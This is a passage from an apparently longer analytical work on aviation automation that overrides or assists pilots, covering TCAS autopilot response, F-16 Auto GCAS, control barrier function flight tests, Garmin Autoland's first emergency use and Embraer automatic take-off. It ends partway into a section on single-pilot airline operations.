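Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot through a new mode that arms when a traffic advisory appears. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, aiming for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. Once the danger has passed, it returns at 1,000 feet per minute towards the altitude the crew had selected. A pilot flying by hand can follow the same manoeuvre on the flight director.

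The pilots keep final authority because they can disconnect the autopilot at any time and either fly the manoeuvre themselves or refuse it. Auto GCAS on fighters also leaves pilots this authority, but the airliner system can fly the manoeuvre only if the autopilot is already on.

Airbus reports that crews on its A350s and A380s left the autopilot on in 91% of encounters that produced an advisory, based on more than 130,000 flights. That suggests pilots trust the system, but there were probably few encounters. There would have been only about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and advisories occurred once per 6,567 flight hours, as in the European data. The automatic response function is standard on both types and on newly built A320s and A330s, but around the start of 2022 it was active on just over 30% of the A320s and A330s in service.

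SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 simulation study from Europe's air traffic research programme, estimated the effect of fitting such a system to all types of airliner. It assumed that 20% of pilots without the system ignored their advisories. Automatic response improved safety significantly if the autopilot began the manoeuvre within four seconds. This held whether half or all of the aircraft had the system, and whether or not the pilots who had ignored advisories now let the autopilot follow them. With delays of five or seven seconds, many measures were worse than with pilots flying by hand.

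According to SESAR, most of the improvement came from a higher response rate. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether pilots who would refuse to fly a manoeuvre themselves will let the autopilot fly it. SESAR had to make an assumption about this, but researchers at Georgia Tech could observe what pilots did.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots in a simulator with a live controller and busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, and encouraged them to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied for the full duration in only 68% of runs. This is another case where the measured compliance rate depends heavily on how compliance is defined.

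Automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs, in which an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of the traffic it is avoiding. One plausible reason is that a crossing climb looks wrong to pilots, because the autopilot starts climbing towards traffic above them.

*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reported that pilots in an earlier study had let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and the controller's instructions conflicted with it, much as at Überlingen. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) also found better compliance overall, but pilots switched off the automatic response in some of the situations where pilots had historically failed to comply by hand.

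Automatic response is better at correcting weak manoeuvres than at preventing refusals. In the European data, 39% of responses to climb and descend advisories were in the right direction but too weak, and an autopilot could correct nearly all of those. In another 27%, pilots did nothing or moved the wrong way, and an autopilot would help only if they left it on. An autopilot that they could not disconnect would correct those cases too, but it would also prevent a crew from intervening when TCAS was acting on a false altitude.

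Automatic response also brings a new problem after the encounter. Pilots in the Georgia Tech experiments had trouble remembering their earlier autopilot modes and the speed or altitude the controller had assigned. An aircraft that has just avoided one conflict could then stray from its clearance and cause another.

Some remedies make pilots less likely to refuse an advisory. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Airbus has added a function that slows an aircraft's climb or descent when a traffic advisory appears close to its assigned altitude. This prevents many unnecessary level-off advisories, so those that pilots still receive are more likely to be necessary.

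## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters in late 2014. Unlike Airbus's automatic response to TCAS, which works only if the autopilot is already on, Auto GCAS can take control from a pilot who is flying by hand. It pulls the aircraft away from the ground without any action from the pilot, who may be unconscious, and then returns control.

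The system addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. Some fighter pilots concentrate so hard on a target that they lose track of their height. Others become disoriented, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the example of a pilot in cloud who feels level but is diving upside down. Hard turns can also draw blood away from the brain until the pilot passes out. That incapacitates the pilot for 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15.

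*Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), an Air Force news story reprinted by DefenceTalk, reports 34 ground-collision accidents among the service's F-16s from 1992 to 2004, with 24 deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the collision-avoidance system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

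### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

The software runs in the background throughout the flight and continuously repeats the same steps:

1. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from navigation data, including GPS.
2. It scans a stored digital map for the height of the terrain around and ahead of the aircraft.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
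4. It compares that path with the terrain plus a safety margin.
5. If the path clears the margin, it does nothing. At the instant the path touches the margin, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

Step 3 keeps the system from interfering constantly. An F-16 diving to fire at a ground target is always on course to hit the ground, so whether it can still pull out is a better measure of danger than its present course.

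Suppose the aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 800 feet per second (about 470 knots), with its wings level. If its speed stays constant, pulling out at a load of *n* g uses up a height of

(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

where *V* is the speed, *γ* is the dive angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g this is about 1,400 feet, and the aircraft is then two and a half seconds from impact. If the recovery starts a second earlier, it leaves nearly 570 feet to spare but may take control from a pilot who was about to pull up. If it starts a second later, the aircraft hits the ground. A real recovery needs somewhat more height, because the aircraft has to roll upright and build up to 5 g first.

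Auto GCAS overrides the pilot, but a conscious pilot keeps final authority because they can end the recovery at any time. The F-16 design also has a separate control that lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery.

### Why preventing a crash comes third

Hobbs and Li list the system's main requirements, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, divide the first into three parts: a recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, must not send the aircraft out of control, and must allow the pilot to intervene.

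Ranking collision prevention last among the system's priorities can prevent more collisions, because pilots can turn off a system that annoys them. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions and every pilot leaves it on. A more sensitive version would prevent 99.9% if left on, but a tenth of pilots switch it off because it keeps interrupting them. If those pilots are as likely to crash as the rest, the more sensitive version prevents only about 90%.

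Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance activation. Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a recovery is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". They define a timely recovery as one in which the aircraft's closest approach to the ground equals the chosen safety margin, so a recovery that leaves more room began too early. In an aggressive recovery, the system uses the maximum pull or pitch rate it is allowed until the aircraft is past its closest point to the ground. A gentle recovery has to start sooner, when the pilot could still have waited and pulled harder. In the 45-degree dive above, a pilot willing to pull 9 g could wait until about 700 feet.

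Research on trust helps explain this caution. According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. In one study of automatic ground-collision avoidance, a pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This is only one pilot's opinion, but it fits the wider finding that people switch off systems with many false alarms. Hobbs and Li also cite evidence that people think better of a system after seeing it behave as its designers described. The avoidance maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a pull, is easy to describe and is roughly what a pilot would do anyway.

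The developers flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test programme. They later adjusted the system's predictions, recoveries and height margins, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

The US Navy was similarly careful with a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). The system takes over only after the pilot has failed to respond to both visual and spoken warnings. The Navy used 16 of the 64 test flights to check that the system would not give false warnings or recoveries over desert and mountains. The tests found only minor anomalies, none of which required a design change.

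Pilots could also trust the system too much and fly closer to the ground because they expect it to save them. Maj. Ken Endicott, a Navy operational test director, told Briggs that the system "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct".

### The student pilot who passed out

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country was training in air combat over Arizona, with his instructor in another F-16. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he said that his vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but that he had no warning that day.

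The turn became a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was unconscious and could not respond to the instructor, who radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, or to the aircraft's voice warnings, which were "altitude, altitude" and then an instruction to pull up.

Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. It rolled the aircraft towards upright and began to pull up. The student woke to the sound of his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled back on the stick. His pull added to the recovery the system had already begun. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

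It is just possible that the pilot would have survived without the system, because he woke up unusually fast. But at 900 feet per second, the aircraft would have covered the remaining 3,000 feet in little over three seconds, and he would have had to roll and pull up correctly while still coming round. With an average blackout of 12 seconds and another 15 seconds of recovery, he would have had no chance.

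### How many pilots the system has saved

Jackman (2016), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, called the rescue the fourth confirmed save. By July 2020, AFRL had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's more recent figure is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

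In December 2026, Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli division, announced a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s and gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Hobbs and Li had already used those numbers in 2023, so either there have been few saves since then or nobody has updated the count.

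An activation counts as a save only if someone judges that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, which is not always obvious because the pilot may have been about to recover. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the Air Force credited the system with saving three F-22s, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. But Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that Lockheed Martin officially counted only the 2020 event.

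Even so, the system has already saved more people than the Air Force expected it to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and nearly as many aircraft. The Air Force's 2012 forecast was ten people and 14 F-16s.

AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but doesn't explain how it reached the figure. The 12 saves can't confirm it without a count of the equipped F-16s that hit the ground anyway. Even if none did, a system that worked only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The system is clearly very good, but the record is too short to distinguish 98% from, say, 90%.

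Automatic ground-collision avoidance also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, compared with roughly half for ground collisions. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system that avoids both, but AFRL said in its account of the July 2020 save that the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions. A roll and a pull also cannot save an aircraft that has lost its engine and is too slow to climb.

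Many US fighters have also lacked the system. In 2022 about a third of Air Force F-16s didn't have it, and Popular Science reported that more than 300 older F-16s with analogue flight controls were awaiting installation. The Navy's newer F/A-18s and its EA-18G Growlers had only a terrain warning. Aviation Week reported that a Growler crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. The Navy has said that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would start fitting the system to both types.

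### The general design: run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, the monitor-and-backup design introduced earlier. The pilot is the primary controller, and the automatic roll and pull is the backup. The system uses no machine learning.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so they don't need to repeat that verification when the pilot or the autopilot software changes. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks that fly aircraft.

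The guarantee holds only if the backup starts while it can still save the aircraft. It is often too hard to calculate in advance every state from which the backup would succeed, so Auto GCAS instead repeatedly calculates whether one particular recovery would still work.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways for a safety system to intervene. One, used by Auto GCAS, is to switch from the pilot's commands to those of a backup controller. The other is to change the pilot's command only as much as safety requires, and engineers often use a control barrier function to calculate the change.

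A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a number, *h*, which is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, *h* can simply be the aircraft's height above the floor. Safety requires *h* ≥ 0 at all times. In its simplest form, the controller ensures this by allowing only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

where *k* is a positive constant. In plain terms, the margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above, it may descend at only 10, and at the floor it may not descend at all. Moving the stick changes an aircraft's pitch before its height, so practical versions include extra terms for how fast the margin is already changing.

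Altunkaya and Özkol used such a version in a simulated F-16. It avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives, and they report no nuisance activations.

### Flight tests on the X-62A VISTA

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They ran the tests in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that either a human or an AI can fly. A human pilot flew it for these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits the functions were meant to enforce.

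Their system, Guardrails, uses a shortcut to avoid some heavy calculation. It continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, which serves as the backup manoeuvre. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path, combined with a check that the aircraft can complete the turn, becomes the working value of *h*. Guardrails then mixes the two sets of commands:

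command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The weight *λ* is e^(−*βh*) when *h* is positive, where the constant *β* sets how sharply the backup takes over. If *β* is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at *h* = 3, half at about *h* = 0.7 and all of it at *h* = 0. For limits on g, Guardrails just caps the command.

The team completed 14 test points on five flights. The limits included a geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross.

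| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, demanding far more than 4 g | Measured load went past the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Aircraft stayed between them, but bounced gently near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed inside |
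| Geofence and floor together | Approached both in a shallow descent | Aircraft banked about 60 degrees, pulled up and stayed within both |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Made repeated attempts, for ten minutes in one test | Aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with slight excesses of g |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. This is encouraging, but if each test had a 19% chance of failure, all 14 would still succeed about 5% of the time. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety system.

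The slight breaches of the g limit show how a mathematical guarantee can fail in practice. The proof applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind, zero angle of attack and a simple control response. The real controls responded differently, so the load exceeded the limit even though the commands stayed within it. A margin of a few tenths of a g would fix this. The system also did not control speed, which fell rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

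The bouncing came from sharing control. Near the floor, the pilot kept pushing down while the backup pushed back, and the balance between them shifted. Giving the backup more weight would reduce the bouncing but also reduce the pilot's control, which the team chose to preserve. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the floor, acting early and gently rather than late and hard, which makes it a nuisance in the strict sense used for Auto GCAS. A fighter pilot in combat would probably prefer Auto GCAS, while blending seems better for flying along the edge of a permitted area for minutes at a time.

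### Why machine override works here

Letting a computer overrule a pilot is worthwhile, by the earlier inequality, if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Auto GCAS prevents many accidents and causes few, for four reasons.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance deals with a single hazard that pilots almost always want to avoid, so the computer doesn't need to understand the mission. Its predictions are also unusually reliable because the ground doesn't move, whereas TCAS has to allow for another pilot who may do the wrong thing. False overrides are rare because the system triggers only after a competent pilot would normally have pulled up. It has control only briefly, so even an unnecessary recovery will usually do little damage.

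Unlike the automation in most of the earlier cases, the backup also uses different information than the pilot does. A disoriented pilot relies on a false sense of balance, while the computer relies on navigation data and a map. If the pilot is unconscious, the computer is the only working controller. MCAS, by contrast, acted on data from the same faulty sensor that confused the crew.

Auto GCAS could fail because of a navigation error or an incorrect map, so it runs hardware and software checks before it commands a recovery. Letting the pilot cancel a recovery protects against those errors, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct one. The designers accepted that risk, and the number of saves suggests that they made the right choice.

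### Would it work on airliners?

Altunkaya and Özkol credit the terrain warning systems already on airliners with a remarkable reduction in accidents, but note that these systems still depend on the pilot to respond. Automatic recovery could help with the remaining cases, and each save could protect hundreds of people. The hazard is as narrow and the ground as predictable for an airliner as for a fighter.

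The late trigger is harder to copy in an airliner. A fighter can pull 5 g and climb steeply, while an A330's flight computers limit it to 2.5 g and its climb depends heavily on its weight and engines. Airliners also tend to hit rising ground in fairly level flight rather than in a dive, so they have to climb over it. An airliner flying at 250 knots and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute needs 20 seconds, or about 1.4 nautical miles, to reach the height of a ridge 1,000 feet above it. The computer would have to act while a competent crew might still be about to turn or climb. It would also have to add thrust, because a pull-up without enough power could end in a stall.

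False recoveries would do more harm in an airliner, because a sudden manoeuvre can injure passengers, as on Qantas Flight 72. An airliner that climbs unexpectedly may also come too close to other aircraft. Suppose the system would prevent one crash in 20 million flights, and one false recovery in a thousand would cause a crash. It would then have to make fewer than one false recovery in 20,000 flights to improve safety, even ignoring the injuries. Descents into airports surrounded by mountains would make that limit difficult to meet.

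The system's record in fighters could not prove that it was safe enough for airliners. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year for 12 years, they would total 1.44 million hours. Even if no harmful failure occurred in that time, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once in 480,000 hours. Civil rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so engineers would have to rely mostly on analysis to show that the system meets that standard.

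A better design for airliners would warn the crew first, as the Navy's system does, and start a gentler recovery only if they did not respond. With two alert pilots, the automatic recovery would seldom activate. It would be most useful when neither pilot could respond, because it would not then interfere with a pilot's own recovery.

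## Automatic landing and take-off: the first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland can fly an aircraft to an airport and land it when no pilot can respond. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, but both pilots on board were conscious. They could have taken back control at any time and chose not to.

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, traces the idea for Autoland to a 1999 crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. Their Learjet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it hit the ground in South Dakota. Garmin, a US avionics company, received its first approval for Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). Many are small aircraft that their owners fly without a second pilot, so a pilot's heart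 attack could leave the passengers with nobody to land the plane.

### How Autoland takes over

AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) and The Air Current describe the sequence:

1. Anyone on board presses a guarded button, or the system starts by itself because the pilot has stopped responding to repeated prompts.
2. The autopilot and automatic throttle keep the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile the software compares airports by runway size, wind, rain and the terrain on the way.
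3. The transponder sends 7700, the code for an emergency. A synthetic voice announces the aircraft's position and plans on the emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency, and the cockpit screens tell the passengers what is happening.
4. The aircraft flies an approach by GPS, lowers its flaps and wheels, and raises its nose just before touchdown.
5. It steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

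A loss of cabin pressure can also start Autoland, through another Garmin function called Emergency Descent Mode. The air at high altitude is too thin to keep people conscious for long, so this mode begins a descent as soon as cabin pressure falls too low. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the aircraft descends to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows if the pilots do not intervene. The software cannot directly check whether the pilots are conscious, so it cannot distinguish two healthy pilots who put on their oxygen masks and leave the controls alone from two who have passed out.

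A pilot can cancel Autoland with the autopilot disconnect button, but Garmin was more worried about passengers doing so by accident. Phil Straub, the head of its aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the company's biggest fears was "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". Garmin therefore designed a touchscreen that lets passengers talk to a controller without putting their hands near that button or the flight controls.

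Autoland cannot go around. If another aircraft is on the runway, or a gust spoils the approach, the system has no second attempt.

### Why Garmin could use less redundancy

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, using Category III equipment that follows radio beams from the runway. The standards require two or three each of the autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation receivers, and the airport must also have suitable equipment. Straub said Garmin expected the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners to put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft.

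US and European regulators generally agreed to relax some of the requirements, because Autoland would take over only when the alternative was usually a crash. A system that failed on one landing in 100 would still save 99 of every 100 aircraft whose only pilot had passed out. But if an airline used the same system for 10,000 landings a year in fog, about 100 would fail, on flights that could have diverted to a clear airport.

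Garmin has not published Autoland's failure rate, and neither Straub nor the FAA would specify which requirements they had relaxed. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits its use in normal operations. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it as well.

### The flight from Aspen

The aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. A workshop in Missouri had fitted Autoland in February 2025. According to Daleo's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers at about 1:43 p.m. on 20 December. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure.

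The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the software selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, which was apparently already the crew's destination.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that Autoland's synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right over the tower's frequency, but the pilots were not incapacitated. Another pilot in the area heard a man on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure. A podcaster flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's pilots explaining that they could talk only on that frequency. Someone else on the radio pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies.

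The tower controller therefore treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. The King Air flew a wide circle to the southeast, landed at around 2:20 p.m., stopped on the runway and shut down its engines. Neither pilot needed treatment, and the aircraft left for Oklahoma City the next day.

### What the operator, Garmin and the authorities have said

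Nearly everything known about the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, Buffalo River Aviation. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said that the system engaged automatically and that the pilots then decided to leave it on because of the cloud, the mountains, the ice forming on the aircraft, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the Garmin systems. He also said that the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over, and that the reports that they were incapacitated came only from the automatic messages. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

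Garmin confirmed the activation and called it the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". That wording does not rule out earlier activations that a pilot cancelled. Garmin later told AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event. It has not endorsed or criticised the pilots' choice.

The FAA first said that the aircraft had landed safely after the pilot lost communication with controllers, and that the agency was investigating. It later added that the findings might lead to changes in training and procedures. The NTSB said only that it was gathering information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings since.

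### Should the pilots have taken over?

The argument for the pilots' decision to leave Autoland on is that it was working and they had many other problems. They did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, so they could not rule out further failures. With Autoland flying, they could concentrate on monitoring the flight, and if their oxygen had failed, the aircraft would have landed without them. US rules also let the captain deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires, which probably answers the objection that the flight manual forbade leaving Autoland on.

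King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies as well as incapacitation. This description is hard to reconcile with the flight manual. Regulators accepted a less reliable system because they compared it with having no pilot, and that comparison does not apply when two fit pilots are at the controls.

Whether the pilots added risk by leaving Autoland on depends on how well they could supervise it. Suppose a crew flying by hand would crash in one such emergency in 1,000, and Autoland fails one time in 100. Pilots who left Autoland on without monitoring it would be ten times as likely to crash as pilots who took over at once. If they watched closely and rescued the aircraft from 90% of Autoland's failures, the two choices would be equally safe. If they rescued it from more than 90%, leaving Autoland on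 would be safer.

Nobody had prepared the pilots to supervise Autoland. The manual supplement describes only in general terms how the system works and does not mention that it can't go around, so a crew might wait for it to abandon a bad approach until it was too late to intervene. The Air Current could not establish that any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots monitoring the system.

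A reader's comment on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* raises a different objection, that the pilots could have flown a better route. The reader says Autoland held the aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains without cabin pressure, then took six more minutes to descend to 10,000 feet. A turn to the west, where the ground is lower, would have allowed a much quicker descent. These figures are unofficial, and the pilots had oxygen. But the example shows what a conscious pilot can contribute, because Autoland is designed to find a suitable runway, while the most urgent need after losing pressure is usually to reach thicker air.

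The reader also suspected that fear had kept the pilots from acting and so, in a sense, incapacitated them. Only the pilots could say whether it had, and it would be unfair to assume so. But if fit pilots are told to take over, they have to judge their own fitness, and lack of oxygen dulls judgement, often without the person noticing. If a rule made pilots ashamed to leave Autoland on, an impaired pilot might switch it off.

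Leaving Autoland on was probably sensible while the pilots were high over the mountains, where they had time to correct a mistake by the system. It is harder to defend for the last few minutes, when they no longer needed oxygen and a failure near the ground would have left them only seconds to respond. They could have cancelled Autoland several minutes before landing, spoken to the tower and landed by hand. If they had then felt unwell, they could have pressed the button again.

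The pilots had to accept everything Autoland did, including the false message and the restricted radio, or disengage it. Garmin could make this choice easier by letting a conscious crew keep the automatic flying while they talk to controllers and correct the announcement. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a complete function is generally safer because it leaves less room for misunderstandings between person and machine. That advantage shrinks when a crew is supervising, because they need to know what the machine will do next.

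The Air Current compares Autoland with the parachute that Cirrus, a maker of light aircraft, fits to its aeroplanes. Pilots have criticised others for using the parachute when they might have landed normally, but its use is now widely accepted, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. Autoland may eventually gain the same acceptance. The Air Current points out, however, that the King Air's pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

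### How much one successful landing proves

The flight showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in icing conditions and busy airspace, on a 41-year-old aircraft. Garmin's flight tests could not fully establish that because the company's crews knew what to expect.

One successful emergency landing is almost no evidence of how often Autoland will work, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that there was still only one recorded activation in a real emergency as of October 2026. The evidence for Autoland's reliability will therefore come mainly from tests and engineering analysis for many years.

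This landing was also fairly easy. Straub said crosswinds had been a particular challenge for Garmin's engineers, but the tower reported only six knots of wind, with a crosswind component of less than five. The controller had cleared the traffic, so the lack of a go-around did not matter. Because both pilots were ready to intervene, a failure might not have ended in a crash. The flight therefore did not fully test the system in the situation for which regulators approved it.

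### Embraer's automatic take-off

Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, has designed an automatic take-off system for routine use with two working pilots. On 30 November 2026 it announced that Brazil's regulator had certified the system for the E195-E2, a regional jet with up to 146 seats. Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, describes the certification as a first for an airliner.

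The pilots activate the system by pushing the thrust levers to the take-off position. They keep the aircraft on the centreline with help from automatic rudder movements. At rotation speed, the software raises the nose instead of the pilot. It then controls pitch and bank during the initial climb and keeps the aircraft on track, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*.

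The system is mainly meant to improve take-off performance. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers about 220 feet every second, and the runway at London City Airport is less than 5,000 feet long. Pilots do not all raise the nose at the same moment or rate, and the standard rules for take-off distance allow for this variation. If software raises the nose more consistently, the aircraft needs less runway at a given weight, or can carry more fuel or passengers from the same runway. Dron (2024), in *Embraer Details E-Jet Auto Take-Off System*, reports Embraer's estimate that this would add 350 nautical miles to the aircraft's range from London City.

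Regulators had to write new conditions because the existing rules were written for take-offs flown by a pilot. Brazil's conditions require Embraer to calculate the take-off distance using the largest error in rotation speed it expects from the system. That distance must not exceed the one in the flight manual, even if an engine fails. Brazil's approval does not authorise the system in the United States, where the FAA proposed its own conditions in October 2026.

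The pilots keep direct control of thrust, so they can presumably still abandon the take-off while there is room to stop. Aviation Week's *Embraer Introduces Automatic Takeoffs For E2 Family* reported in 2024 that the pilots would also keep their hands on the control yoke, as in an automatic landing. Embraer told FlightGlobal that a failure was "very improbable" and that, if one occurred, the pilot could take over safely and smoothly.

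The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents pilots at many North American airlines, opposes Embraer's automatic take-off system. Ryan (2026), in *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, reports that the union asked the FAA to require an immediate override, as well as visual and audible alerts if the system fails. It also questioned how the system would handle engine failures and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), and argued that Embraer had provided no data to show that automatic take-off is safer. The union has an interest in keeping pilots in control, but it is right that consistent take-offs are not necessarily safer.

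The override will be hard to use in time. If the nose did not rise and the pilot took three seconds to notice and pull back, the aircraft would use another 660 feet, more than an eighth of the runway at London City. If an airline uses the performance gain to carry more weight, even less runway is left for a late takeover. The conditions on rotation speed cover the system's normal errors, such as small sensor inaccuracies, but not a complete failure. The union therefore asked Embraer to show that the aircraft meets the take-off requirements both with the system and when a pilot flies by hand, which would be more useful than a disconnect button alone.

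Training matters for the same reason. Taking over from the system during rotation is a new task, and pilots would have much less time to do it than the crew of Air France 447 had. They are unlikely to do it well if they have never practised it. An Embraer executive told Aviation Week in 2024 that pilots would "probably" need no extra simulator sessions, but that may be true only of learning to switch the system on.

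## One pilot instead of two: the European study of reduced airline crews

Embraer designed its automatic take-off for two working pilots. Manufacturers have also asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider airliners with only one pilot at the controls for part or all of the flight.

Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board, but one can sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Airline rules do not allow either. The EU requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and the US requires at least two on every airline flight.

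Pilots already fly alone for short periods, while a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes. eMCO would extend these periods to between two and two and a half hours. Airlines now carry extra pilots on the longest flights so that each pilot can sleep, and eMCO could reduce the number they need.

### What the second pilot is for

In most of the earlier cases, people checked a computer. A second pilot also checks the first pilot, which automation does only to a limited extent.

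The second pilot cross-checks what the first has set or decided, and so catches slips such as a wrong altitude setting. The second pilot also shares the work, takes over if the first falls ill, and objects to bad decisions. An objection does not always help. On Air France 447, the monitoring co-pilot told his colleague several times to descend, but the aircraft kept climbing.

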